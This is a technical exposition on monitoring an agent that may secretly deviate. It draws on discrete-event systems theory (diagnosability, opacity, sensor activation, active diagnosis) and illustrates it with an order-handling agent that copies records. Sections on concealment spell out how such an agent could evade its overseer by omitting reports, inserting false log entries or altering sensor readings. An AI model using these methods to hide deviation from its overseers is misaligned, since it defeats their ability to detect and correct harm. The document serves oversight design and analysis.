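| What the overseer watches | Sensors installed | Average number switched on |
|---|---|---|
| c and d throughout | 2 | 2 |
| c; after a copy, d; after the order closes, c and d | 2 | 10/7, about 1.43 |
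| c; after a copy, b; after the next record is read, c and d | 3 | 8/7, about 1.14 |

All three methods detect the deviation by the seventh event. No policy that meets this deadline can cost less than 8/7, because one sensor must always be on and a second must be on when an incriminating copy may come next. The policy with the lowest running cost requires an extra sensor, so the firm has to weigh the price of installing it against the lower running cost.

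A later deadline would reduce the average further, to 71/70 (about 1.01) if the overseer counted copies and made the check only after every tenth one. But an agent that deviated immediately after a check could then copy eleven records before the overseer was certain, compared with two under the original deadline.

### Finding every valid policy

Checking a given policy takes polynomial time. The modeller writes the policy as an automaton, runs it alongside the system, relabels each event as hidden whenever its sensor is off, and applies the usual test. For the three-step policy and the order-handling agent, the combined system has at most 33 states until the alarm.

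Cassez and Tripakis use a two-player game to find the policies. The modeller first fixes a deadline of k events. Player 1 represents the overseer and chooses a set of events to watch. Player 2 moves the two copies of the system from the twin-plant test and tries to keep them looking alike. After each watched event, Player 1 chooses again. Player 2 wins if the deviating copy reaches k events after h while the honest copy still matches it.

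Player 1 sees only the watched events, so it must make the same choice whenever those events are the same. The modeller therefore replaces single positions in the game with sets of positions, as a state estimator does with states. Working backwards from the positions where Player 2 has won, the modeller discards every choice that lets Player 2 force a win. The remaining choices form what Cassez and Tripakis call the most permissive observer, which lists every safe set of sensors after each possible record. A policy meets the deadline exactly when it always chooses one of these sets.

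For the order-handling agent with a deadline of seven events, suppose the overseer has followed the policy with b and has just seen a copy and then the reading of the next record. An honest agent will now close the order, while a deviating agent will copy again. At this point, the most permissive observer allows seven of the 16 sets of sensors, those that contain c and at least one other event.

Finding every policy that works can take a lot of computation. The size of the game grows with the square of the number of states, in proportion to k, and exponentially with the number of events. Solving the game can take time exponential in its size, so the total time can be doubly exponential in the number of events. For the order-handling agent, Player 1 has up to 11 × 9 × 11 = 1,089 positions and Player 2 has up to 16 times as many. One more observable event would roughly double the size of the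 game and square the bound on the time needed to solve it. Cassez and Tripakis point out that the modeller could keep only the smallest safe sets, since any set that contains one of them is also safe. They leave open how to find every policy that works for some deadline when the deadline isn't fixed in advance.

The modeller can calculate the lowest-cost policy from the most permissive observer, using a known method for games scored by long-run averages. The cost need not be the number of active sensors. For instance, if one device registers both a and b, watching both may cost less than watching a alone on a separate device.

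Instead of solving the game, Wang and colleagues use an algorithm that starts with every sensor on in every situation. It switches off one sensor in one situation, makes any further changes that feasibility requires and tests whether the system is still diagnosable. If not, it reverses the changes. The overseer cannot reduce the resulting policy any further, though a different policy may require less sensing.

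The modeller can distinguish situations by the state of the system alone or also by the last few events. The policy that watches only c and d needs just the state. The better policy, which sometimes watches b, also needs the last few events, because in state D1 the overseer must watch b if the agent has just finished an order with a copy, but not if it has just deviated. Distinguishing situations more finely can therefore lead to a better policy, but it takes more computation.

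### When someone else is listening

Yin notes that an intruder may overhear the reports that sensors send to the overseer. Extra sensors never hinder detection, but they can only weaken secrecy, because every report that helps the overseer distinguish two runs also helps the intruder. The overseer therefore needs enough sensors to detect the deviation, but few enough that the intruder doesn't learn what the firm wants to hide.

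Bollig writes opacity as G ¬K_a P s, meaning that at every point (G), observer a does not know (¬K_a) that the secret s has occurred in the past (P). Because the formula names the observer, a modeller can require that the overseer eventually know of every deviation and that the listener never know. These two requirements contradict each other if the listener hears every report and has the same model as the overseer, because it can then draw every conclusion the overseer draws. In that case, no choice of sensors or policy can inform the overseer without also informing the listener, so the overseer needs at least one source that the listener lacks.

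If the order-handling agent's overseer sees c and d, the firm can hide the deviation from a listener by encrypting either report, because a listener who hears only one of them can't detect it. If the firm also wants to hide the copying itself, it has to encrypt c. Either way, it has to be careful how it reacts, because a listener who notices that the agent has suddenly stopped work may guess why.

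A sensor policy can undo this protection. Suppose the reports of c are encrypted and those of d are not. If d is always on, a listener learns only that orders are closing. Under the three-step policy, the overseer saves energy by switching d on only after a copy, so a listener who knows the policy can infer from the first report of a closed order that the agent has copied a record.

When the firm wants to detect one thing and hide another, a single open channel may be enough. Suppose a thief could intercept a record while the agent is copying it, so the secret is that a copy is currently in transit. If c has its own signal, every copy reveals the secret. With the mask that merges c and d and reports a separately, the listener is never certain before the overseer's alarm that a copy is in transit. It learns of a copy only when the order has closed. The mask delays the overseer by one event,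 but the overseer still detects the deviation at the eighth event. The mask would not work if the copies had to stay secret from the listener afterwards too.

More general methods search for such arrangements automatically. Yin and Lafortune's *A General Approach for Solving Dynamic Sensor Activation Problems* extends the most permissive observer to a class of properties that includes diagnosability with a deadline and opacity. *Enforcing Opacity in Discrete Event Systems via Delayed Observations* (2026) builds a similar structure for a delayed form of opacity and searches it for the best policy. For systems that behave randomly, *Synthesis of Dynamic Masks for Information-Theoretic Opacity in Stochastic Systems* (2025) treats the problem as a Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential decisions with random outcomes, in which each action selects the next sensor configuration.

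These methods are best understood when the listener hears exactly what the overseer sees. The problem is harder if the overseer sees everything and decides which events to announce, because it then has different information from the listener. Yin reports that nobody has studied an overseer who chooses both what to watch and what to pass on. Yin also counts problems with observers who each see something the other does not among the hardest open problems in the field. A firm with one private line avoids that difficulty if the overseer also hears everything on the open line.

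### From a failed test to a set of sensors

In practice, a modeller can choose the sensors as follows:

1. Make every event visible that any available sensor could register, and run the twin-plant test. If the system fails, no smaller set and no policy will work.
2. If it passes, start again with the sensors that the firm already has. If the test fails, write out the two look-alike runs it finds.
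3. Compare the runs and add a sensor that would tell them apart. If they contain the same visible events in a different order, this may take two sensors.
4. Repeat the test until the system passes, then try removing each sensor in turn.
5. If running costs matter, look for a policy that uses the remaining sensors less.

Suppose the firm already logs closed orders (d). The always-copying agent passes the test when every event is visible but fails when only d is. The test returns two runs, habcdabcd… and abdabd…, that both give the record dd…. Only the deviating run contains c, so the modeller adds a sensor for c, and the agent then passes.

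If the firm had started with a log of copies instead, the test would have found a deviating run with a copy in every order and an honest run with a copy in every second order. Both runs contain all four events, so the modeller has to compare how often the other events occur between copies rather than look for a missing event. Each of a, b and d occurs twice as often between copies in the honest run, so also observing any one of them would distinguish the two runs.

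Separating one pair of runs does not guarantee that the agent passes the test, since another pair may still look alike. A modeller who started with no sensors might first find a deviating run and an honest run without copies, and add c to the observed events. The next test would still fail, this time with an honest run that contains copies. Each round adds at least one event, so the procedure ends after at most as many rounds as there are events.

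The selective agent fails at step 1. For example, the test can find the runs habcdabd… and abcdabd…, in which the agent copies in every second order. To check whether a sensor could help, the modeller erases h from the deviating run. If the result is identical to the honest run, no sensor for the events in the model can separate the two. If the runs still differ, they differ in an event that no available sensor registers, and a new kind of sensor might help.

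Even an exact match may only mean that the model is too coarse, for example because event c covers copies sent to both couriers and rivals. The modeller should then split the event and run the test again. If the runs still match at the finest detail any sensor could record, the firm has to change what the agent can do or put it in situations where an honest agent would act differently.

A deadline can also be impossible for any set of sensors to meet. A firm that must not lose a second record to the always-copying agent can discover this at step 1 by running the test with a deadline of six events. The test fails even with every sensor on.

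## How concealment is enforced and what defeats it

The tests for diagnosability and opacity treat the agent's possible behaviour and the overseer's record as fixed. An agent that wants to stay hidden may be able to change either. Engineers developed methods for this to protect privacy, such as when a phone user wants to hide a hospital visit from a location service. Yin divides these methods into those that restrict what the system does and those that change what the observer learns, by withholding or editing reports. Each method requires control over certain things, so an overseer can use the theory to work out what a concealing agent would need to control.

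### Blocking revealing behaviour

A supervisor is a controller that watches a running system and blocks some of its events. Here it serves the party with the secret, not the overseer. Formally, it is a function S that assigns a set of allowed events to each observation. It can block only events defined as controllable in the model, and it cannot force an event to happen. L(S/G) is the set of runs that remain possible when S supervises the system G.

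Suppose the selective agent has a supervisor that sees c and d, as the overseer does. After an order with a copy, the supervisor blocks c until the next order has closed. The agent can no longer produce cdc, so its deviation is opaque, but it gives up half the copies it could have made.

By blocking c, the same supervisor leaves the always-copying agent with an order it can never close, since copying is that agent's only possible event in D2. A supervisor that could block only a would have to stop the agent from opening any order after the first one with a copy. Because it can't see h, it would have to do this to honest agents too. This would make the deviation opaque, but only by stopping all work.

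*Concurrent Secrets* (Badouel, Bednarczyk and colleagues, 2007) describes the most permissive supervisor, which enforces opacity while blocking as little as possible. With one observer and every event controllable, it allows a run exactly when the run looks innocent at every stage. If no run meets this condition, no supervisor can enforce opacity. *Supervisory Control for Opacity* (Dubreil, Darondeau and Marchand, 2010) gives an algorithm for a supervisor that can block only some events.

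Concealment is harder to enforce when several observers are looking for different secrets. Blocking a run to protect one secret may remove the innocent look-alike that protected another, so the designer has to repeat the calculation. In one of Badouel's examples, every round exposes another run and the calculation never ends. In another, the most permissive supervisor has to count events without an upper limit, which no finite automaton can do.

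A designer can also remove individual steps from the system before it starts, as *Verification and Enforcement of Strong State-Based Opacity for Discrete-Event Systems* (Han, Zhang and Li, 2024) proposes. This needs no assumption about which controllable events are observable, and in the worst case it takes no longer than testing for opacity. But it is less precise if the model's states record too little. For example, removing the selective agent's step from D2 to D3 hides the deviation by ending all later copying. To keep a copy in every second order, the designer would first have to split the D states according to whether the previous order had a copy.

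### When the observer knows the rule

A supervisor that hides a secret from an observer unaware of the supervisor may fail once the observer learns how it works. As Yin explains, an unaware observer accepts any innocent run in L(G) as an explanation for what they observe. An observer who knows how the supervisor works accepts only innocent runs in L(S/G), because the supervisor would have blocked the others.

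For example, suppose a supervisor inside the selective agent blocks all copying until h has occurred, then allows a copy in every second order. This is possible because the agent, unlike the overseer, knows when it has deviated. An overseer who knows only the general model sees a record that an ordinary honest agent could have produced. An overseer who also knows the supervisor's rule is certain of the deviation at the first copy, because this agent never copies while it is honest. Knowing how an agent behaves when honest can therefore help detection as much as adding another sensor.

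Random choices can restore some of the lost secrecy. If a deterministic supervisor sees the same events as an observer who knows the supervisor's rule, the observer always knows which events the supervisor is blocking. *Opacity Enforcing Supervisory Control using Non-deterministic Supervisors* (2020) avoids this by letting the supervisor choose among several decisions. According to Yin, such supervisors can make some systems opaque that no deterministic supervisor can, but the structure needed to design one is doubly exponential in size.

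*Opacity Enforcing Supervisory Control with a Priori Unknown Supervisors* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer that doesn't know the supervisor's rule in advance but overhears each decision as the supervisor issues it, perhaps because the decisions travel over an insecure channel. In the paper's example, the observer sees one event and then overhears three decisions, so it knows that at least three more events have occurred. That leaves two possible states, one of them secret. The second-to-last decision blocked the only event that leads to the other state, so the observer knows the system is in the secret state. If the supervisor blocks nothing at that point, both states remain possible and the secret is safe.

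Their algorithm finds a supervisor whenever one exists, regardless of which events each side can see and which the supervisor can block. It treats the problem as a game in which the supervisor must never let the observer become certain. Because the supervisor may not see everything the observer sees, it has to track every estimate the observer might have. An eleven-state system has 2,047 possible estimates, which form more than 10⁶⁰⁰ sets. *Opacity with powerful attackers* also uses a game for a similar problem, in which attackers know which inputs the system currently allows.

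### An open question about decidability

When the observer knows the whole rule, and the observer and the agent's supervisor each see something the other does not, nobody has found a general algorithm for designing the supervisor or proved that none exists. For example, the supervisor might see orders open while the observer sees them close. Yin reports that the question has been open for nearly two decades and considers it one of the most fundamental in the study of opacity.

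The observer's conclusions depend on which runs the supervisor allows, but the designer needs to know those conclusions to decide what the supervisor should allow. This problem is more manageable if one side sees everything the other sees, because it can then work out what the other has observed. Otherwise each side has to guess, and Cui, Ma and colleagues note that the known methods for repeatedly improving a design may never produce a final one.

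| What the observer knows about the supervisor | What the two sides see | Is there an algorithm? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Any events | Yes |
| The decisions it overhears | Any events | Yes, since 2026 |
| The whole rule | The observer sees everything the supervisor sees | Yes, since 2026 even if the supervisor can't see every event it blocks |
| The whole rule | The supervisor sees everything the observer sees | Yes, under further conditions |
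| The whole rule | Each sees something the other does not | Unknown |

The further conditions concern three sets of events: those the observer sees, those the supervisor sees and those the supervisor can block. *Opacity Enforcing Control Synthesis* shows that a most permissive supervisor always exists, and that a finite automaton can implement it if certain of these sets contain others.

The first row of the table applies to an overseer who has a model of what the agent could do but not of the rule it follows. The open question affects an overseer who has studied the agent closely enough to know its rule and wants to know whether a different rule would have kept the deviation hidden despite that knowledge.

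### Withholding reports

A release rule limits which events reach the observer without changing the system's behaviour. Releasing nothing hides a deviation as long as an honest run is possible and silence is not itself suspicious. Yin therefore describes the design problem as releasing as much as possible without revealing the secret.

Suppose the overseer learns of copies only from the agent's own reports. An agent that copies in every order can leave every second copy out of its reports. The record is then cddcdd…, the same as that of an honest agent that copies in every second order. Knowing this rule doesn't help the overseer, because the rule never alters an honest agent's reports, so every innocent explanation remains possible. The agent had to give up half its copies under a supervisor, but under this rule it gives up none, and the firm loses half of its information about copies.

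A release rule can also delay reports until the secret has expired, a method that Ji, Wu and Lafortune (2018) mention in *Enforcement of opacity by public and private insertion functions*. This suits a secret such as a person's location an hour ago, but it cannot hide a permanent deviation unless the delay never ends.

### Inserting and editing entries

An output filter adds false entries to the record, and more powerful filters can also remove or replace real ones. Wu and Lafortune introduced filters that only add entries, called insertion functions, in *Synthesis of insertion functions for enforcement of opacity security properties*. When the system produces an event e after the observable sequence s, the filter sends a string of false entries followed by e. The theory assumes the observer cannot tell a false entry from a real one.

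To deceive an observer who is unaware of it, the filter must have a response to every sequence the system can produce, because it cannot stop the system. The altered record must also look innocent at every moment, since an observer who becomes certain even briefly has learned the secret.

Two filters for the always-copying agent show how much depends on whether the overseer knows the rule. The overseer sees c and d, and both filters add false entries for closed orders:

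| Filter | Deviating run with real record cdc | Honest run with real record cddc |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a d before every copy except the first | cddc | cdddc |
| Adds a d only if the previous order also had a copy | cddc | cddc |

Either filter deceives an overseer who doesn't know about it, because an honest agent could produce each of these altered records without a filter. But an overseer who knows the first filter can undo it by deleting one d before every later copy. The record cddc then becomes cdc, which proves the deviation. With the second filter, cddc may be an altered deviating record or an unaltered honest one, and even an overseer who knows the filter can't tell which.

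Ji, Wu and Lafortune prove that if some insertion function hides the secret from observers who don't know the function, then some insertion function, perhaps a different one, hides it from observers whether or not they know the function. Discovering a carelessly designed function can expose the secret, but an overseer cannot rely on this because a well-designed function still hides the secret after being discovered.

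If the log had a separate entry for copies sent to a rival firm, which honest agents never send, inserting other entries could not make that one look innocent. The agent would need an edit function, which can also erase or replace entries. *Opacity Enforcement Using Nondeterministic Publicly Known Edit Functions* (Ji, Yin and Lafortune, 2019) shows that, for filters that insert and erase, random edits may hide a secret from an observer who knows the rule even when fixed edits cannot.

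Restrictions on the filter also affect whether concealment is possible. Li, Hadjicostis and Li (2020), in *Extended Insertion Functions for Opacity Enforcement*, let a filter insert entries after a real event as well as before it, which protects more systems. They also consider filters that may insert only certain symbols. Duan and colleagues study a filter that can make only certain changes to hide a secret event, such as h, from an unaware observer. They give a necessary condition for concealment and a sufficient one. Checking both takes polynomial time, with at most 16n⁴ combined states for a system of n states, or 234,256 for eleven states. The result is inconclusive if a system meets only the necessary condition. Exact methods exist but can take exponential time.

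An edited record is also less useful to everyone else who reads it. A firm that relied on the second filter's log would count orders that never existed. In privacy applications, the system can give trusted users a decoding method to recover the real events. An agent hiding something from its own firm can't share such a method with it, so the false entries may eventually contradict the firm's accounts.

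### Which of these methods an agent can use

A supervisor requires control over behaviour, a release rule requires control over the sensors or their reports, and a filter requires control over the record.

| What the agent controls | How it stays hidden from an overseer of c and d | Most it can copy unnoticed | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only its own choice of actions | It copies in every second order | One record in two orders | No sensor for a, b, c or d |
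| Reports of copies | It leaves out every second copy | One record in every order | A record of c that it cannot alter |
| Entries for closed orders | It adds a closed order between copies | One record in every order | A record of a, b or d that it cannot alter |

Almost any agent has some control over its own actions. The selective agent can choose not to make a second copy, so it is in effect its own supervisor. Such an agent needs only one run that stays hidden, even if the system as a whole isn't opaque. *Existential Opacity for Discrete-Event Systems with State Observations* defines a version of weak opacity for this purpose, with an observer who sees states instead of events. In its example, a robot that goes straight to a secret location reveals this to the observer, but one that waits a step first produces the same observations as a robot on an innocent route.

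If this definition counts short runs, even the always-copying agent has the property, because habcd looks like abcd. An overseer needs to know whether some deviating run can stay hidden *forever*, which the twin-plant test determines.

An agent that controls its own actions may still be unable to hide its objective if someone else can influence its situation. *Synthesis of Opacity-Enforcing Winning Strategies Against Colluded Opponent* (Shi, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2023) studies a game in which a player pursues a secret goal while an opponent tries to expose it to an observer. The players take turns, both see everything, and the opponent cannot contact the observer directly. If the player has a strategy guaranteed to reach the goal but none that is also guaranteed to hide it, the opponent can make any winning strategy reveal the goal. Choosing moves at random does not help the player.

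For example, an agent might want one particular customer's record. A dispatcher on the overseer's side could assign it that customer's order only right after an order in which the agent made a copy. The agent would then have to either leave the record alone or copy in two consecutive orders, which would reveal it.

Control over the record is less common, and the firm can often prevent it. According to *Opacity Enforcement by Edit Functions Under Incomparable Observations* (2024), a filter cannot edit an event that it does not see. Duan and colleagues add that the filter cannot insert or replace an entry if the observer reads the relevant sensor directly. An agent that writes its own log has an edit function, even if no one meant to give it one, but an agent that only passes through a door with a sensor does not.

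### Detection when someone can alter the readings

Lin, Lafortune and Wang (2024), in *Diagnosability and Attack Detection for Discrete Event Systems under Sensor Attacks*, work out when an overseer can still detect a fault although an attacker has access to some of the sensor readings. For each step tr whose reading the attacker can alter, the model gives a set of strings A_tr, and the attacker may replace the event with any string in the set. If the step is a copy, c, the set might contain:

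- c, which leaves the reading unchanged
- the empty string ε, which deletes it
- d, which replaces it with a false reading
- cd, which inserts a false reading after it

The set may be the same for every occurrence of an event, or it may depend on what the attacker has seen so far. A run s can therefore lead to several records, and Φ(s) is the set of them. The system is CA-diagnosable (CA for "cyber-attack") if it meets the usual definition of diagnosability with Φ in place of the projection P. This means the overseer has to rule out every honest run that could have led to the same record, with or without alterations.

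To test for this property, the modeller adds the attacker's options to the automaton by replacing each vulnerable step with the strings in its set, then runs an ordinary diagnosability test on the result. Lin and colleagues prove that this gives the right answer if the attacker cannot add or remove the fault event itself and can add or remove only a limited number of events overall.

One example is a protection relay that trips a circuit breaker when too much current flows through a power line. The overseer sees only two readings, overcurrent and zero current. In normal operation, the current drops to zero after an overcurrent, but if the relay or the breaker fails, the overcurrent continues. Both failures are diagnosable if nobody interferes.

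If an attacker replaces the overcurrent reading that follows a failure with a zero-current reading, the record looks normal and the overseer can't detect the failure. If the attacker can only insert a zero-current reading after each overcurrent reading, the altered record still differs from a normal one, so detection is possible. But the overseer needs a new diagnoser built for the altered readings.

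Lin and colleagues also offer a quick check. They conclude that a system that is diagnosable without an attack stays diagnosable under one if the attacker can never make two different events look the same. This check compares events one at a time, which is not enough if replacements differ in length. Suppose the overseer of the always-copying agent sees a, b, c and d, and the attacker replaces every c with dab. The four events still look different from each other, as a, b, dab and d, but an order with a copy now appears as abdabd, exactly like two orders without copies, and the deviation stays hidden forever. A strict limit on the total number of added readings would rule out this attack, but the relay attacker who inserts a reading after every overcurrent has no such limit either. The quick check is safe only if the modeller also makes sure that the overseer can tell where one altered event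 ends and the next begins.

The same theory covers a helper who alters readings to make a fault easier to detect. Suppose the overseer sees a, b and d, and a colleague who also sees copies adds a second d whenever an order with a copy closes. The overseer can then tell which orders had copies, even though the log doesn't record copies. Lin and colleagues prove that a helper can make an undiagnosable system diagnosable only if the helper sees something the overseer does not.

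### Detecting the alteration itself

An overseer may be able to prove that someone has altered the record, even without knowing what really happened. For example, if c and d are both visible, an unaltered record cannot be cc, because every order has to close before the next copy. Someone must have deleted a d or added a c.

Lin and colleagues treat alteration as a fault. To test whether every alteration will be detected, they add an artificial hidden event after each altered reading and check whether that event is diagnosable. They call an attacker stealthy if the system could have produced each of the attacker's records without interference. If a stealthy attacker can also leave any reading unchanged, the overseer can never detect any of its alterations.

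### Suppressing the record of a copy

Suppose the overseer of the always-copying agent sees c and d, but the agent can delete c from the record. If it deletes every instance of c, the overseer sees only what it would see without a sensor for c. Even if the overseer also has sensors for a and b, the record looks like that of an honest agent that never copies, so the overseer cannot detect the deviation from it.

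The alteration is also stealthy, because some honest agents have no reason to copy. If showing no copies would attract attention, the agent can delete only every second copy and look like an honest agent that copies as often as the job allows. Whether it deletes every copy or every second one, it takes a record in every order.

An independent record of c restores detection. The network operator that carries the copies could keep this record in a log, as long as the agent can neither add nor delete entries. The overseer ignores the agent's reports about copies and uses the operator's log together with the log of closed orders. This gives the overseer a true record of c and d, so it is certain of the deviation by the seventh event, as before. The agent must also be unable to alter the log of closed orders, since it could otherwise add false orders between its copies. A reliable record of a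 or b would work equally well. In general, the firm can check whether its monitoring withstands alteration by running the twin-plant test with only the sensors that the agent cannot influence.

The two records must also show the order of events, or at least cover short periods. Suppose the operator reports only how many copies it carried each day. An honest agent that closes m orders in a day makes at most m/2 + 1 copies (rounded down), while an always-copying agent makes at least m − 1. With five or more orders a day, these ranges don't overlap, so the deviation can be detected from the first full day after it begins. A single running total since the agent started work would give no fixed deadline for detection, because a long honest period without copies could offset many later copies.

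The agent's log is still useful once an independent record exists. If honest agents never delete entries, the first copy that appears in the operator's log but not in the agent's proves the deviation at the third event after h. An agent that doesn't know about the second record would reveal itself sooner by hiding its copies than by reporting them. But if the agent's log sometimes loses entries by accident, a single missing copy doesn't prove deviation, and the overseer has to wait for the second copy in a row.

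## Restricting or probing the agent

Because no sensor for a, b, c or d is guaranteed to catch the selective agent, the overseer has to change the agent's options or circumstances so that the agent can serve its concealed objective only by doing something an honest agent would not do.

### Active diagnosis

Active diagnosis makes a system diagnosable by restricting it. In *Active Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems*, Sampath, Lafortune and Teneketzis (1998) do this with a supervisor that acts for the overseer instead of the agent. The supervisor cannot block h, and it must be able to observe every event it blocks. They look for the largest set of behaviours that such a supervisor can enforce and in which every deviation is detected.

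In the paper's main example, the restriction barely limits the controller. A pump feeds a valve that can stick open or shut, and the only sensor shows whether anything is flowing. The controller must start the pump and open the valve when there is demand, then stop the pump and close the valve when demand ends. It may do each pair of actions in either order. If it always opens the valve before starting the pump and stops the pump before closing the valve, the pump never runs while the valve should be shut, so a valve stuck open goes undetected. If it starts the pump first, the sensor detects flow through a valve stuck open before the controller has tried to open it. The supervisor allows the uninformative order, provided that the controller starts the pump first the next time.

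A largest diagnosable behaviour does not always exist. Suppose the agent deviates at the outset in every run of one set, and never deviates in any run of another. Each set is diagnosable because the overseer already knows whether the agent deviates, but their union may not be. Removing runs can also destroy diagnosability, for example if the always-copying agent has to stop before its second copy.

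Sampath and colleagues avoid both problems with the following procedure:

1. Build the diagnoser and find its indeterminate cycles, in which a deviation can stay hidden. Discard every run that completes such a cycle more than a chosen number of times.
2. Discard further runs until a supervisor could enforce what is left.
3. Find the points where the system may now come to a halt with the overseer still uncertain, and remove them.
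4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

The procedure always ends and produces both a supervisor and a diagnoser for the restricted system. Choosing a larger number in step 1 allows more turns of a cycle, which leaves the system more freedom but can delay detection.

The later steps take only polynomial time once the diagnoser exists, but the whole problem is harder. Hu and colleagues report that active diagnosis is EXPTIME-complete. EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in exponential time, is provably larger than P, so no polynomial-time method can handle every case. For systems made of several parts, Hu and colleagues give conditions under which a separate supervisor for each part is enough, so the modeller doesn't have to build the combined system.

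Faster detection can also require more memory. *Optimal Constructions for Active Diagnosis* (Haar, Haddad and colleagues, 2013) constructs a controller that uses as little memory as possible and detects a fault within twice the shortest achievable delay. Achieving the shortest delay may take far more memory. The journal version, published under the same title (Haar, Haddad and colleagues, 2017), adds a method for finding the least restrictive controller that meets a given deadline.

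### Blocking copies and forbidding them

A supervisor can expose the always-copying agent, which no set of sensors can do. If the supervisor forbids copying in the order after one with a copy, honest agents lose nothing, but the deviating agent gets stuck in that order. The overseer, who sees c and d, observes cd and then silence. Sampath and colleagues treat this kind of silence as an artificial event called "Stop", and here it proves the deviation. The firm loses one record instead of two, but the overseer must know how long an honest order can take to conclude anything from the silence.

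With the selective agent, the same block is counterproductive because it makes the deviation opaque. Blocking every copy would end the harm but leave the overseer just as unable to detect the deviation. If c is the only event the supervisor can block, active diagnosis has no solution for this agent, because honest and deviating agents can both handle orders without copies forever.

The firm learns more if it forbids copying without making it impossible. Suppose it has someone else send records to couriers and banks, and tells the agent never to copy. In the model, this removes the step from N2 to N3 but leaves the deviating agent all its steps. Any copy the overseer sees then proves deviation. The proof can come as early as the third event after h, and the overseer needs only a sensor for c instead of the two sensors it needed before.

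An agent that deviates and never copies still goes undetected, so the system is not diagnosable in the strict sense. But the system meets the weaker requirement for dormant faults, with c as the indicator and no delay. The undetected agent does none of the copying the firm wanted to prevent, though it could still harm the firm in ways the ban does not address, such as by memorising records.

Under the ban, the firm cannot have an agent that completes every order alone. Whoever sends the records instead must also be monitored, though that person's work may be easier to check, especially if the order specifies the destination.

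An overseer can limit the loss of usefulness by restricting the system only when there is a reason to. *Active Fault Isolation for Discrete Event Systems* (2023) describes a method that leaves the system alone until the overseer has detected a fault, then uses a supervisor to identify the type of fault quickly. A firm could do the same to learn whether a deviating agent is selling records or sabotaging orders. But the overseer must already be able to detect a deviation, which is the difficulty with the selective agent.

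### Redesigning the work

Automated planning, the study of how to compute sequences of actions that reach a goal, has its own version of this approach, called goal recognition design. It asks how many steps an agent can take before its goal shows, then looks for changes to the environment that reduce the number. The measure is worst-case distinctiveness (wcd). Pozanco, Pereira and Borrajo (2024), in *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign*, define it for two goals G′ and G″ as

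wcd(G′, G″) = max { n : some sequence of n actions begins both a plan for G′ and a plan for G″ }.

The value for a whole environment is the largest value for any pair of goals. It corresponds to the longest path in the twin-plant test, except that here the observer sees every action.

In their example, a robot stands in the middle of the bottom row of a five-by-five grid, and its goal is one of the two top corners. It can move up four times and still be on a shortest route to either corner, so the wcd is 4. The designer then removes one action, the first step up from the starting square, so the robot has to begin by moving left or right. If it takes a shortest route, that first move reveals its goal. The wcd falls to 0, and both corners are still six steps away.

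This result depends heavily on the assumption that the robot takes a shortest route. A robot willing to take eight steps can go left, up, right and then straight up the middle column. After six steps, it stands halfway between the corners with its goal still hidden. The definition can allow such detours by including plans up to b times as long as the shortest. With b = 4/3, the wcd of this grid is 6 both before and after the change, so the redesign does not help against an agent willing to take two extra steps to hide its goal. All the experiments in the paper use b = 1.

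Those experiments cover 300 environments from five standard planning domains. The program first computes the plans an agent might use, then tries removing one action, then two, and so on, rejecting any change that makes a goal unreachable. In one of the two grid domains, it lowered the average wcd from 4.2 to 1.8, while a method from 2014 reached 2.2. In the other, the two methods found equally good designs, but the new one took about one second and the old one two minutes. These averages include only environments that both methods improved. On measures of how clearly plans reveal information, or how little they reveal, the new program improved only about 16% of environments within its 15-minute limit. The rest either had no better design of this kind or were too large to search in time.

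*WoRD* notes that when the wcd is large, the best plans for different goals may still share a long opening, during which no inference method can tell the goals apart.

### Instructions that make deviation stand out

An overseer can also leave all actions available and specify how an honest agent should use them. Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018), in *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments*, describe a robot that builds either chairs or tables. Both have legs, so the robot can show that it is building a chair by starting with the seat or the back. They call a plan j-legible if what the observer sees fits at most j of the candidate goals, and prove that deciding whether such a plan exists is EXPSPACE-complete. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) replaces this count of goals with a distance between the robot's true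 goal and the probabilities an observer would assign to each goal.

This research assumes that the robot wants the observer to understand it. Instructions can make the idea useful even when the robot doesn't want to be understood. If the firm tells every chair-builder to start with the seat, a robot that starts with the legs has disobeyed, whatever its reasons.

Karabag, Ornik and Topcu (2019), in *Optimal Deceptive and Reference Policies for Supervisory Control*, calculate which instructions would expose an agent most. The overseer gives the agent a policy, which sets the probability of each action in each state, and then sees the states the system passes through but not the actions. The agent may have a harmful goal that it wants to reach with at least some given probability. If R is the distribution of state sequences under the instructions and Q is the distribution under the agent's actual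 behaviour, the overseer measures the difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(Q‖R) = Σ Q(x) log (Q(x)/R(x)).

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same and infinite if the agent sometimes does something that never happens under the instructions. It also limits how well any statistical test can detect the deviation. The overseer looks for instructions that accomplish its task often enough and maximize the smallest divergence available to the agent. For fixed instructions, finding the agent's least conspicuous behaviour is a convex problem, so it is comparatively easy to solve.

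Their first example has four states. The agent chooses an action in the starting state s₀, and s₃ is the harmful outcome. The overseer wants the system to reach s₁ or s₂ at least 90% of the time, and the agent wants it to reach s₃ at least 10% of the time. One action, β, leads to s₃ 10% of the time, so if the overseer prescribes β, the agent gets what it wants by obeying, and the divergence is zero. Another action, α, never leads to s₃, so if the overseer prescribes α, a single visit to s₃ proves disobedience, and the divergence is infinite. Prescribing α works the same way as forbidding the order-handling agent to copy.

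Usually no instruction rules out the harm completely, and then the overseer's problem is hard because it is not convex. In a convex problem, a solution that no small change can improve is the best overall. A second example shows how this property fails in the overseer's problem. The overseer has no task of its own, and the agent must take action γ to reach its goal of visiting either q₁ or q₂. The agent ends up in q₁ 40% of the time and in q₂ 60%.

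| Instruction | Chance of q₁ | Chance of q₂ | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always α | 0.32 | 0.08 | 1.30 |
| Always β | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.22 |
| α or β with equal probability | 0.235 | 0.115 | 1.20 |

Mixing the two instructions is worse than using either alone, so the divergence has two peaks with a dip between them. A program that starts near β and accepts only improvements will stop at β and miss the better instruction. Rewriting the problem in other variables would not help, because both peaks would remain. Karabag and colleagues therefore offer an algorithm that searches for a local peak but is not guaranteed to converge.

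They also give a simpler method, which chooses the instructions that make the harmful outcome least likely for an obedient agent. In the table, this selects β, under which the chance of reaching q₁ or q₂ is 30% instead of 40%. But α exposes a disobedient agent better, because such an agent reaches q₂ far more often than an obedient agent would under α. In a test on a four-by-four grid, however, the simpler method did as well as the elaborate one.

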